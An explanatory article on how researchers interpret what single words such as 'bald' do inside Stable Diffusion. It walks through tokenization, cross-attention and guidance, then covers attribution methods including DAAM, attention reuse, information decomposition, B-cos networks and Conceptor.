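# How researchers have tried to explain what single words such as "bald" mean to Stable Diffusion

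## How Stable Diffusion turns a word into an image

Stable Diffusion is a family of computer models that generate images from written prompts, such as "a photo of a bald man". The company Stability AI released the first version to the public in 2022 with its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The release helped researchers because they could examine how the model worked. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *What the DAAM* that outsiders could not do this with Google's Imagen or OpenAI's DALL-E 2, because the companies had restricted access to them.

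It is worth looking inside the model because its pictures alone show little about how it represents a word. If a prompt produces a hairless head with the word "bald" and a head with hair without it, the word had an effect. The pictures don't show whether the model has anything that corresponds to baldness, or whether "bald" just makes it more likely to produce a kind of photograph in which hairless heads are common. Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways to find out what a model like this associates with a single word. "Bald" is a hard test for all of them because it is an adjective that describes an absence, so there is no object in the picture to point at. It also has a different meaning in "bald eagle", since that bird has a feathered head.

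### From prompt to tokens

Tang and colleagues divide models of this type into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), a denoising network gradually turns random noise into an image, and an autoencoder converts between pixels and the compressed form of the image that the denoising network handles. The steps below are for version 1.x, whose details are best known.

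Before any of these networks runs, a small program called the tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, units of text with an entry in a fixed vocabulary. It puts everything in lower case, starts from single characters, and joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of merges until none applies. Frequent words end up whole and rarer ones stay in pieces. In the examples for the *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, a reimplementation of this tokenizer, "magnificent" is one token and "magnificently" is two. *51 Ways to Spell the Image Giraffe*, a talk about tokenization, reports that the brand name "louisvuitton" has its own entry and that the vocabulary allows 51 ways of spelling "giraffe", including as a single token.

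The vocabulary has 49,408 entries by default, according to the documentation from Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run these models. Anyone can look up a word in the vocabulary file, which is public as part of OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14*. A short, common word like "bald" very probably has its own entry. If so, the prompt "a photo of a bald man" becomes six tokens, one for each word. An entry that ends a word is different from an entry with the same letters at the start of a longer word. If the tokenizer split "baldness" into "bald" and "ness", the first piece would be a different token from the adjective "bald", with separately learned numbers.

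### From tokens to contextual encodings

The text encoder always works on exactly 77 positions. The tokenizer therefore adds a marker for the start of the text and one for its end, which makes eight tokens here, and fills the other 69 positions with padding. Suzuki and Wang, in *AI Applications Lecture 16*, set out what happens next in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each token has a stored vector of 768 numbers, its token embedding, in a table of 49,408 rows (some 38 million numbers in all). The encoder looks up the row for each token and adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position:

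$$x_i = E_{\text{token}}[t_i] + E_{\text{position}}[i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. The token embedding of "bald" is the same in "a photo of a bald man" and in "a bald eagle over a lake". Twelve layers of processing then add context. In each layer, an operation called self-attention brings information into each position from itself and earlier positions. A small network then transforms each position separately, widening its 768 numbers to 3,072 and narrowing them back to 768. Both operations add their result to what was already there, so part of the original embedding can persist. The final output is again 77 vectors of 768 numbers, and the one at the position of "bald" is its contextual encoding.

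The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions to give matching images and captions similar vectors. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, which two of the model's developers wrote, describes the encoder as "fixed, pretrained", meaning that its weights did not change while the denoising network learned to produce images. Whatever the encoder has stored about "bald" therefore comes from matching captions to pictures. The denoising network then learned from captioned images how to use the encoder's vectors. An account of what "bald" means to the model may need to cover both what the encoder stores about the word and how the denoising network uses it, since the two could differ.

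### Removing noise, with the text as a guide

The denoising network works on a compressed form of the image instead of its pixels. The autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per location, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 by 64 by 4 (16,384 numbers). Generation starts by filling this grid with random noise determined by a number called the seed. The network estimates the noise in the grid, and a separate rule called the scheduler subtracts some of it. These two steps repeat, commonly 50 times.

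The network acquired this ability through a simple exercise. During training, a program added known noise $\epsilon$ to the compressed version of a captioned image, and the network had to predict that noise from the noisy grid $z_t$, the step $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$. Training adjusted the weights to make the squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

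Under this objective, the word "bald" in a caption helps the model only by making the noise easier to predict. Anything that tends to accompany the word in captioned photographs can help in the same way, so the objective doesn't require the model to learn a concept of baldness.

The text enters through cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, placed this operation in several layers of the denoising network, which is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. At each of these layers the network holds one vector for every region of the image. Cross-attention computes

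$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the vectors of the image regions and $\tau(y)$ for the 77 contextual encodings. The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ give each region a query and each token a key and a value. The dot product of a region's query and a token's key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, is the score for that pair, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key. For each region, the softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives the tokens positive weights that sum to one. The region then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values.

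This example uses invented numbers and a prompt of only three tokens. It follows one region of the image, at the top of the man's head. Each query and key has four numbers, so the divisor is 2. Each value has two numbers.

| Token | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photo | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| bald | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (4, −2) | (2.66, −1.33) |
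| man | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) |
| Total | | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (2.75, −0.75) |

The network uses the result, (2.75, −0.75), to update its vector for the region. "Bald" dominates this result because of both its weight, two thirds of the total, and its value. If its value had been (0, 0), the word would have contributed nothing, even with the same weight of 0.67. The weights always add up to 1, so removing "bald" would raise the weights of "photo" and "man" to 0.27 and 0.73, and the region would receive (0.27, 1.73). The result would change partly because "bald" is missing and partly because the other two words count for more. In the real model, removing "bald" could also change the encoding of "man", because a word's encoding can depend on the words before it in the prompt.

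The real operation is also much larger. Each region divides its attention weight among all 77 positions, including the markers and padding. Each layer runs several copies of the operation in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices, and the model repeats the process at every denoising step. Layers between the cross-attention layers pass information from one image region to another, so what a region took from "bald" can later affect regions where the word had hardly any weight.

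### Guidance and decoding

A network trained this way tends to follow the prompt only loosely, and Stable Diffusion compensates with a trick called guidance. At each step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and a generic one without it. In the usual implementation the model then uses

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{generic}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{generic}})$$

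where $s$ is the guidance scale. The same network can make both predictions because, in training versions 1.3 and 1.4, the developers left out the text 10% of the time. Their model card uses a scale of 7.5 in its code examples. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the generic prediction at some point of the grid is 0.20 and the prompted one 0.24. The guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50, well beyond either.

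*Interactive Visual Learning for Stable Diffusion* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser tool in which users can change the guidance scale. In its demonstration, a scale of 7 gives a realistic image close to the prompt, while 1 and 20 give images that are hard to interpret or exaggerated. Even a faint association with a word can look strong in the finished image, because the model multiplies the slight shift that the association causes in each prediction by about seven at every step.

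After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass. The decoder doesn't use the prompt, so "bald" can only influence the image before this point. The decoder can also blur or distort fine detail (CompVis describe the autoencoder as lossy).

### What later versions changed

Much of this is specific to version 1.x. Stability AI built version 2 with a U-Net of 865 million weights and a different text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. This encoder is a CLIP-type model that was trained separately, so a token embedding from version 1.5 has no meaning in it. SDXL, the next major release, runs two text encoders and joins their outputs, so "bald" has two contextual encodings. The 3.x versions add a third encoder, T5, which was trained on text alone, and replace the U-Net with a transformer. The transformer uses joint attention, in which text and image positions exchange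 information in both directions.

That last change matters most to anyone trying to explain a word. In version 1.x, the contextual encoding of "bald" shapes the image but stays the same through all 50 steps. With joint attention, the vector at the word's position changes from layer to layer as the image takes shape, so researchers no longer have one fixed vector to study. A finding about a word in one version is therefore at best a hypothesis about the next.

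### Where the meaning of a word could be

Researchers could look for what "bald" means in five places in version 1.x. The token embedding is the most convenient because it is a single vector that never varies, but the denoising network never receives it directly. The network receives the contextual encoding, which makes that a better candidate, though it already mixes the word with whatever came before it in the prompt. Cross-attention shows how much weight each region of the image gives to each token, at every layer and step.

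The other activity of the denoising network is harder to interpret, because by then the word's contribution has merged with the noise, the other words and the neighbouring regions, and no part of it is labelled "bald". The finished images show the combined result. With enough seeds, they can reveal that a word adds things it does not describe, a tendency known as entanglement, but they cannot locate the cause.

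### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation at any of these places can be good in two senses. It is plausible if it looks right to people, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. Tang and colleagues measured plausibility when they asked people to rate how well a heat map reflected a word. A map of "bald" that highlights the scalp would score well even if the model didn't rely on that region to make the man bald. A faithful explanation can also look implausible. The padding positions after a word can take in information from it, so some of the word's effect could in principle come from those positions. A faithful explanation would then have to include the padding, which most viewers would find strange.

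Observation alone cannot show whether a number inside the network causes what appears in the image. Suppose some number is high whenever the image shows a bald man. It might cause the baldness, be a by-product that no later layer uses, or respond to something else that bald men in photographs tend to share. Researchers can test whether it is a cause by changing the number and keeping the prompt, the seed and everything else the same. The baldness should change only if the number causes it. Changing the model's internals in this way is called an intervention, and only an intervention shows an effect directly.

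In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) generated an image from "lemon cake" and then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake. They used Imagen, not Stable Diffusion. When they kept only the seed the same, the new picture had an entirely different structure. When they also reused the attention weights from the first image, the composition stayed and the kind of cake changed. So in Imagen, the attention weights help determine the layout. Reusing them at every step could keep too much of the original image. When a prompt was edited to ask for a car instead of a bicycle, the car came out as a bicycle.

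They also multiplied the weights of a single word by a factor between −2 and 2, for instance to make "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy. Stable Diffusion users do something similar at an earlier point. Suzuki and Wang explain that popular software lets users write "(bald:1.5)", which multiplies the word's contextual encoding by 1.5 before the denoising network receives it.

Interventions can put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach. A softmax cannot produce a negative weight, so an image made with a factor of −2 shows how the network reacts to an input unlike any it had in training. Tang and colleagues also found, in pilot experiments on Stable Diffusion, that even small changes to the input produced significantly different images. A changed image is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of "bald". To support an explanation, an intervention has to move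 the hairline in the predicted direction, and an equally large intervention elsewhere in the model has to leave the hairline unchanged.

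## Heat maps that show where each word acts

Cross-attention gives every token a weight at every region of the image, so mapping where a word acts seems to require little more than collecting those weights. Tang and colleagues did this with a method called DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps). For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", it produces separate heat maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking", each laid over the finished picture.

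Tang and colleagues also considered two kinds of methods that researchers use more often to build attribution maps. Gradient methods calculate how much each pixel would change if the word's vector changed slightly. In Stable Diffusion, this requires a backward pass through the network for every pixel and across all denoising steps, which Tang and colleagues judged intractable. Perturbation methods change the input and compare the outputs, but the outputs had been unstable in their pilot experiments. If removing "bald" also moves the man to the left, a pixel-by-pixel comparison picks up the move as well as the change in his hair. Attention weights avoid both problems because the model already computes them while generating a single image.

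### From attention weights to a map

DAAM records the weight of a word at every region, for each attention head, in each cross-attention layer, at each denoising step. These small maps differ in resolution from layer to layer, and the deepest layers give the coarsest ones. DAAM enlarges each of them to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and adds them all up:

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{h}\tilde F_{t,i,h,k}[x,y]$$

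Here $k$ is the word, $t$ the denoising step, $i$ the layer, $h$ the head and $\tilde F$ the enlarged map. The sum makes sense only if a region inside the U-Net corresponds to the same area of the finished picture. This is roughly true of the network's convolutions, which work on small neighbourhoods, but less true of its self-attention layers, which carry information between distant regions. DAAM doesn't follow the word's influence through the self-attention layers.

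To get a yes-or-no mask instead of a graded map, DAAM keeps every pixel that reaches a fraction $\tau$ of the word's own highest value:

$$D_k[x,y]\ \ge\ \tau\,\max_{x',y'} D_k[x',y']$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the map for "bald" peaks at 200 and $\tau$ is 0.4. The mask then contains every pixel at 80 or above. If another word's map peaks at only 10, its threshold is 4. If that map is 5 across most of the picture, the mask covers most of the picture, although 5 is only a sixteenth of the threshold for "bald". Every word therefore gets a mask, even one to which the model gave hardly any weight.

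### Agreement with outlines and with raters

Tang and colleagues first tested whether the maps of nouns match the objects in the picture. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate 100 images from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and another 100 from captions in which they had swapped nouns at random to make unlikely scenes. Two annotators outlined the named objects by hand. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area that the mask and the outline share divided by the area that either covers, averaged over all objects and given here as a percentage.

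| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former (learned from outlines) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg (learned from outlines) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| STEGO (no outlines) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Whole image as the mask | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| DAAM, $\tau$ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |

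The 80 classes are the kinds of object that COCO labels. Mask2Former can recognise only those, so it scores much lower on other nouns. DAAM does well for a method that wasn't trained on object outlines. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that part of its lead over STEGO probably comes from being given the object's name in the prompt, which STEGO isn't. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, DAAM's scores on the 80 classes stay between 57.9 and 64.7. Tang and colleagues summed over all layers and denoising steps because leaving some out lowered the scores.

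Nobody can draw an outline around "running" or "bald", so Tang and colleagues asked people to judge the maps for words in general. They sampled 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech, 2,800 word–prompt pairs in all, and generated an image and a map for each pair. Three raters from a pool of fifty then scored how well the highlighted area reflected the word, on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". The researchers discarded a pair if any of its three raters found the word too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough judgements. Their average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. Adjectives, verbs, nouns and proper nouns averaged about "good", with more than 90% of ratings at "fair" or better. Numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair".

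A rater who approves of a highlighted scalp for "bald" might approve of the same map for "head". Tang and colleagues concede a similar point about one of their own examples, where the map for "quickly" could just as well explain "running". They write that they aimed to show the maps were plausible, since without the ratings the maps might have been "meaningless blotches". That is a fair defence, but in their conclusion they claim that the outlines and ratings together prove the method correct. The two tests can't prove this, because neither checks whether the image depends on the weights in the map. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, they claim more modestly that the tests validate the method.

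### Why the map of an adjective spreads

The result most relevant to "bald" comes from comparing the masks of grammatically linked words. Tang and colleagues parsed 1,000 COCO captions and compared the masks of about 8,000 word pairs. For an adjective and its noun, 62.4% of the adjective's mask lay inside the noun's mask, while 77.6% of the noun's mask lay inside the adjective's, so the adjective's mask was typically larger. They had expected the noun's mask to contain the adjective's. If "bald" behaved like the average adjective, its mask would cover most of the man and a good deal of the room, even though the word describes only the top of his head.

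The two masks also overlap less than the grammatical link between the words would suggest. Their mean intersection over union was 51.1, compared with 47.5 for pairs of unrelated words and 66.6 for pairs that refer to the same thing. Some of the spread could come from the threshold, since an adjective with a weak, flat map gets a large mask. The figures are also averages over the adjectives in COCO captions, and an adjective that describes a part of the body could behave differently from "large" or "blue".

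Tang and colleagues suspected that an adjective changes more of the picture than the noun it describes, so they varied the adjective in a fixed scene. They started with "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and then "wooden". To keep the layout the same, they reused the attention maps from the first prompt, as Hertz and colleagues had done with cakes. The map for "rusty" covered much of the image, and the shed wasn't clean. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Changing a ball rolling down a hill from "bumpy" to "spiky" replaced the rugged ground with blades of grass. Changing the colour of a car tinted the street behind it. They suggest measuring that tint, for example as extra green in the background once the car is cropped out, but they report no figure. They note that such entanglement is sometimes desirable, since rusty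 shovels tend to lie in rusty places.

Because the maps were fixed, the attention weights were the same for all three shovels, so the differences between the sheds must have come from the values that those weights multiplied. One explanation is that "wooden" was given the broad map of "rusty", which applied the value of "wooden" to the walls as well. *ColorEdit* (2024) describes a similar effect in image editing: when the map of a colour word extends into the background, the background changes colour too. But "shed" comes after the adjective in the prompt, so its contextual encoding could also contain information about "wooden". In that case the walls could turn wooden even if the adjective's own map covered only the shovel.

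There is good evidence that nouns pick up their adjectives in this way. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated images from prompts of the form "a red car" with ten different colours. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the colour from one word's attention map alone. Averaged over the five colours they report, the probe was right 84% of the time from the map of the colour word, 43% from the map of "car" and 10% from the map of "a", which is no better than guessing. This fits the word order, because "a" comes before the colour word and so its encoding can't include the colour, while "car" comes after it.

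A probe can detect "red" from a map, even though the map contains only weights and no colours, because the weights depend on the token's key. A different encoding gives a different key and a slightly different pattern. The result shows that the pattern varies with the colour, but not that the model uses this variation to make the car red.

An adjective can move the map of its noun to a different object. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, gave Stable Diffusion 2 existing pictures of a carrot beside an eggplant and computed DAAM-style maps for the word "carrot". With "an orange carrot" in the prompt, the map highlighted the carrot, but with "a purple carrot" it highlighted the eggplant. The same thing happened in pictures with the colours swapped, so training on orange carrots can't fully explain the shift. They also had the model redraw a picture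 of a table and a round clock. The prompt "a square table and another object" added square shapes to the clock and left the table nearly unchanged. The distortion disappeared when they removed "square" from the prompt.

In a picture of two men, then, a map for "man" might depend partly on whether the prompt includes "bald", and "bald" might act partly through "man". *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) argues that even a perfect attention map fails if the encodings themselves mix the words. It describes a method called ToMe, which changes the encoding of the marker at the end of the text. For "a yellow cat and a white dog", that encoding also contains the colours, so ToMe replaces it with the marker's encoding from "a cat and a dog", which reduces the number of yellow dogs. DAAM's map for "yellow" does not show the influence that the word has through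 the end marker.

### Two similar nouns in one picture

Tang and colleagues found a related problem with nouns. Stable Diffusion often generates only one of the animals when given the prompt "a giraffe and a zebra". To test whether similarity was the cause, they generated 1,000 images from prompts that name two objects. About half of the prompts paired things of the same kind, such as two wild animals, and the rest paired things of different kinds, such as a cake and a bus. Annotators found both objects in 52% of the images for similar pairs and 61% for dissimilar ones.

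The masks of similar nouns also overlapped more, by 46.7 on average compared with 22.9 for dissimilar nouns. When the overlap was low, 72% to 78% of the images were correct, compared with only 10% to 36% when it was high. The maps are clearly useful for predicting this failure, but it is harder to say whether the overlap causes it, because when a picture has only one animal, both words can only map to that animal. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that words with similar encodings tend to get similar attention maps, though this link weakens as denoising proceeds. Similar encodings could therefore cause both the overlap and the missing animal.

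A word's heat map can mislead when its object is missing from the image. In an example from *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion was asked for a cat and a frog but drew only the cat. The map for "cat" highlighted the cat, while the map for "frog" highlighted regions unrelated to frogs. The paper calls such maps "misleading and inaccurate" as explanations. They do accurately record where the attention weights went, but a viewer would take the highlighted region to be where "frog" had affected the image. *Attend-and-Excite* adjusts the generation until each subject's token reaches an attention weight of at least 0.8 somewhere in the image. With this change, both animals appeared, and each word's map highlighted the right one. So a word's attention weight does affect whether its object appears.

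### Changing the maps to see what follows

The cake experiment by Hertz and colleagues is the clearest evidence that attention weights affect the image. They reused the weights from the first image but took the values from a new prompt with "pumpkin" in place of "lemon", and even the lemons beside the cake turned into pumpkins. The layout therefore came largely from the weights and the content from the values. In another test, they kept only the weights for "butterfly" and changed the rest of the prompt. The butterfly kept its shape and appearance in each new setting, so the effect can be limited to a single word.

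This supports DAAM only indirectly. The network was Imagen, and Hertz and colleagues transplanted the separate map of every head at every step, averaging them only for display. DAAM shows only a sum, and two sets of maps with quite different effects could have the same sum. The experiment shows that the individual maps behind a heat map affect the image in one model, but it doesn't establish whether the bright area of the finished heat map is where the word mattered.

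The same operation is less reliable in Stable Diffusion. Liu and colleagues found that when they reused the cross-attention maps in every layer, a dog didn't turn completely into a rabbit and a black car couldn't become coral. Both edits worked without the reused maps. Reusing the maps of words that the edit hadn't changed could also spoil the result. They conclude that a map contains features of its word as well as positions, so reusing it keeps some of the old word's features in the new image. This doesn't fit well with Tang and colleagues' example, in which cars changed colour even though all the maps stayed fixed. Both findings rest mainly on example images, without success rates that would show which is typical.

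Liu and colleagues also found that much of the layout comes from the self-attention maps, which relate image regions to one another and involve no words. When they reused these maps from layers 4 to 14, the edited picture kept its structure and the edit still succeeded. A word can therefore influence the shape of a head through calculations that DAAM doesn't record.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, replaced attention with a measure of how much the model's predictions depend on a word. They take an image, add noise to it, and let Stable Diffusion 2.1 predict that noise with and without the word in the prompt. The difference at location $j$, squared and added up over noise levels, is the information that the word carries about that location:

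$$m_j=\frac12\int \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\big(\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid y,c)\big)_j^2\right]d\alpha$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image with noise at level $\alpha$, $y$ is the word and $c$ is the rest of the prompt. In an invented example, adding "bald" at one noise level changes the prediction at the scalp from 0.20 to 0.28 and the prediction at the wall from 0.20 to 0.21. The squared differences are 0.0064 and 0.0001, so the scalp counts 64 times as much as the wall. This method is a form of perturbation, but the objection of Tang and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because both predictions start from the same noisy image and so the two versions cannot diverge.

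Kong and colleagues then compared the measure with actual edits. In their opening example, they changed one word in the description of a real photograph and generated the edited picture. Their map was strong when the edit had an effect and weak when it had almost none, but the attention map didn't reflect the difference. They also report that their measure locates adjectives, adverbs and verbs better than attention does, which makes it the more promising of the two methods for "bald". However, the formula is exact only for a perfect denoiser, and with a real network the result may be too high or too low.

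### When a word finds its place

DAAM adds up the maps from all the denoising steps, so it also hides when a word acts. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, recorded the maps separately at each of 30 steps. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 structured prompts, using the same 16 seeds for each. They measured how spread out each map was using entropy, which is high when the weight covers many locations and low when it is concentrated in a few. They also measured how much each map changed from one step to the next.

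In Xiao and Legrady's main example, a bird on a branch, the maps were broad and shifted a great deal in the early steps, then changed only slightly. This agrees with Hertz and colleagues' observation that the composition is settled early in the process. It also suggests another reason why DAAM's maps look wide, since the sum includes the early steps, when a word's weight is still shifting. Xiao and Legrady divide the process into four phases, but they chose that number to make their display readable and don't claim that the model has four stages.

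Xiao and Legrady also compared pairs of words. The maps for "apple" and "table" mostly separated into object and support, while an adjective such as "red" tended to share its region with "apple". This seems more reassuring than the result from Tang and colleagues, whose maps for adjectives spread widely, but the two are hard to compare because Xiao and Legrady show the overlap as pictures, not scores. Eight people tried the tool and mostly found it useful. Xiao and Legrady worried that users would take the maps as proof of causes, so their instructions described the maps only as summaries derived from attention.

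### Building the explanation into the network

All of these maps come from a model that nobody designed to be explained. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, changed the model instead. They rebuilt the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from B-cos layers, a type of layer that has no constant terms and gives a large output only when its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input. For any particular input $x$, the whole network then reduces to a single matrix multiplication:

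$$f(x)=W(x)\,x$$

The output is a sum with one part for each prompt token, so it can be divided among the tokens. If $C_i$ is the part from token $i$, added up over all pixels and colour channels, the token's relevance is

$$S_i=\frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|}$$

The main version of their model receives the token embeddings directly, before the text encoder can mix them, and ignores the padding and the markers. Each share therefore belongs to a single token. As a check, they rebuilt an image of a penguin in a green hat from these parts, and after a correction for brightness the result closely matched the original. The match isn't perfect because the sum leaves out the noisy image and the step number, which also affect the output. $W(x)$ also depends on the prompt, so removing a word would change the shares of the others, and a 20% share doesn't mean that a fifth of the picture would disappear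 with the word.

The relevance scores do reveal some failures. When the model drew no shark for a prompt that asked for one, "shark" scored 0.18%. Across the training captions, "flamingo" averaged 27.8% and "a" 3.0%. Adjectives varied widely: "pink" averaged 19.1%, "green" 12.4% and "red" 9.3%, but "white" averaged 4.85%, the same as the symbol "&", and "cute" 2.3%, less than a comma. "Fluffy" had almost no relevance in many samples. Replacing "small" with "big" changed a few colours but not the structure.

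Bernold and colleagues warn that high relevance doesn't mean that the model understands a word correctly. It might, for example, connect "flamingo" with purple and draw a purple cloud. Similarly, a faithful score for "bald" could be high because the word makes the man older or puts him in a suit. The method also produces worse pictures than an ordinary network. They trained their model on 100,000 captioned images of five subjects (bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins) at 64 by 64 pixels. The scores describe this small model, not the one that Stability AI released.

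A second version of their model does use the full text encoder, and its results hint at what DAAM's word maps leave out. The marker at the end of the text contributed more than any actual word, and 70 padding positions together made up about 45% of the total. Bernold and colleagues advise caution with these figures because the sum captures much less of this version's computation, but the figures fit the evidence that colours leak through the end marker.

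### Maps for transformer-based generators

Newer generators need a different kind of map, because in a transformer with joint attention the vector for "bald" keeps changing as the image takes shape. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for Flux, an image generator of the same general design as Stable Diffusion 3. The method adds tokens for concepts such as "dragon" or "sky" alongside the prompt. At each layer, these concept tokens take in information from the image and from one another, but they don't affect the image or the prompt. To draw the map, the method takes the dot product of each image region's output vector with each concept's output vector, instead of using the attention weights.

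They tested the maps against outlines in 4,276 photographs. The new maps reached an mIoU of 71.0, compared with 59.9 for Flux's own cross-attention weights. DAAM scored 64.6 with SDXL and 47.6 with Stable Diffusion 2, though these figures reflect the different models as well as the method. The gap was much wider in photographs with several kinds of object, where the new maps scored 51.4, the raw weights 27.0 and DAAM with SDXL 11.0. So the weights aren't the best source even of plausible maps. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports related evidence from Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. How well a layer separates objects correlates with the size of its value vectors, which a map of weights leaves out.

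Helbling and colleagues' method produces better outlines, but by design its concept tokens can't affect the picture. Someone could add "bald" as a concept to an image whose prompt never mentioned hair and still get a neat highlight on the scalp. Their benchmark consisted of real photographs, which no prompt had produced, so those tests couldn't measure any word's effect on an image. Such a map can show where Flux represents something like baldness, but not what the word "bald" did to put it there.

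## Describing a word as a weighted mix of other words

In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024) tried to describe what a word adds to an image, which a heat map of where the word acts can't show. Their method, Conceptor, looks for a weighted mix of other vocabulary entries that makes Stable Diffusion produce the same images as the original word. For "president", the mix includes "Obama", "Trump" and "Biden".

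### How Conceptor finds a mix

Chefer and colleagues first had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate 100 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a president". They then searched for a pseudo-token, an artificial token embedding that could take the place of "president" in the prompt. The pseudo-token $w^*$ has to be a weighted sum of embeddings that are already in the vocabulary:

$$w^*=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i w_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0$$

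Here $w_i$ is the embedding of a vocabulary entry, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $n$ is 50. They didn't learn each weight separately. Instead, they trained a small network $f$ that takes in a token embedding and puts out its weight:

$$\alpha_i=f(w_i)=\sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 w_i)\big)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Since the weight depends only on the embedding, words with similar embeddings tend to get similar weights.

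The training repeats Stable Diffusion's original noise-removal training, but with the 100 generated images and a prompt that contains the pseudo-token. At this stage the pseudo-token is $w^*_N$, the sum over all the candidate words. The first loss term, $L_{\text{rec}}$, is the squared error between the real and predicted noise, as in the original training.

Only the small network $f$ changes during training, and Stable Diffusion itself stays fixed. The second term keeps the explanation short by pushing the full sum towards the same direction as the sum of its 50 highest-weighted words:

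$$L_{\text{sparsity}}=1-\cos(w^*,w^*_N),\qquad L=L_{\text{rec}}+0.001\,L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

After at most 500 training steps, Conceptor keeps those 50 words and drops the rest.

The following mix for "bald" is invented. It has three candidate words, and each embedding has two numbers instead of the 1,024 in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Word | Embedding | Weight | Weight × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
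| scalp | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| shaved | (0, 2) | 0.3 | (0, 0.6) |
| elderly | (2, 1) | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Sum | | | (0.9, 0.8) |

If Conceptor kept only the top two words, the pseudo-token would be (0.5, 0.6). Its cosine with the full sum is 0.99, so the sparsity loss is only about 0.01. Conceptor could therefore drop "elderly" from the explanation with almost no increase in the loss, even if that word produced the man's wrinkles.

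Because Conceptor doesn't allow negative weights, it can't describe an absence by subtracting one word from another. For example, it can't express "bald" as "head" minus "hair", so it has to use words already associated with hairlessness, such as "shaved".

### What the mixes contain

For some concepts, the mix consisted mostly of famous people's names. The mix for "president" contained Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon, Lincoln, Clinton and Washington, and that for "composer" contained Schubert, Beethoven and Chopin. When Chefer and colleagues removed such names, the pseudo-token reproduced the original images much less well. In one picture of a president, lowering the weight of "Trump" left a man who looked like Obama. They conclude that the model blends well-known examples, which would be a form of memorisation that a search for exact copies of training images would miss.

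Fifty words are too many to explain a single image, so Conceptor can also shorten the list for that image. It removes one word from the mix, generates the image again from the same seed, and compares the result with the original using CLIP's image encoder. If the similarity score is above 95, Conceptor leaves the word out. It repeats this until it can't remove any more words.

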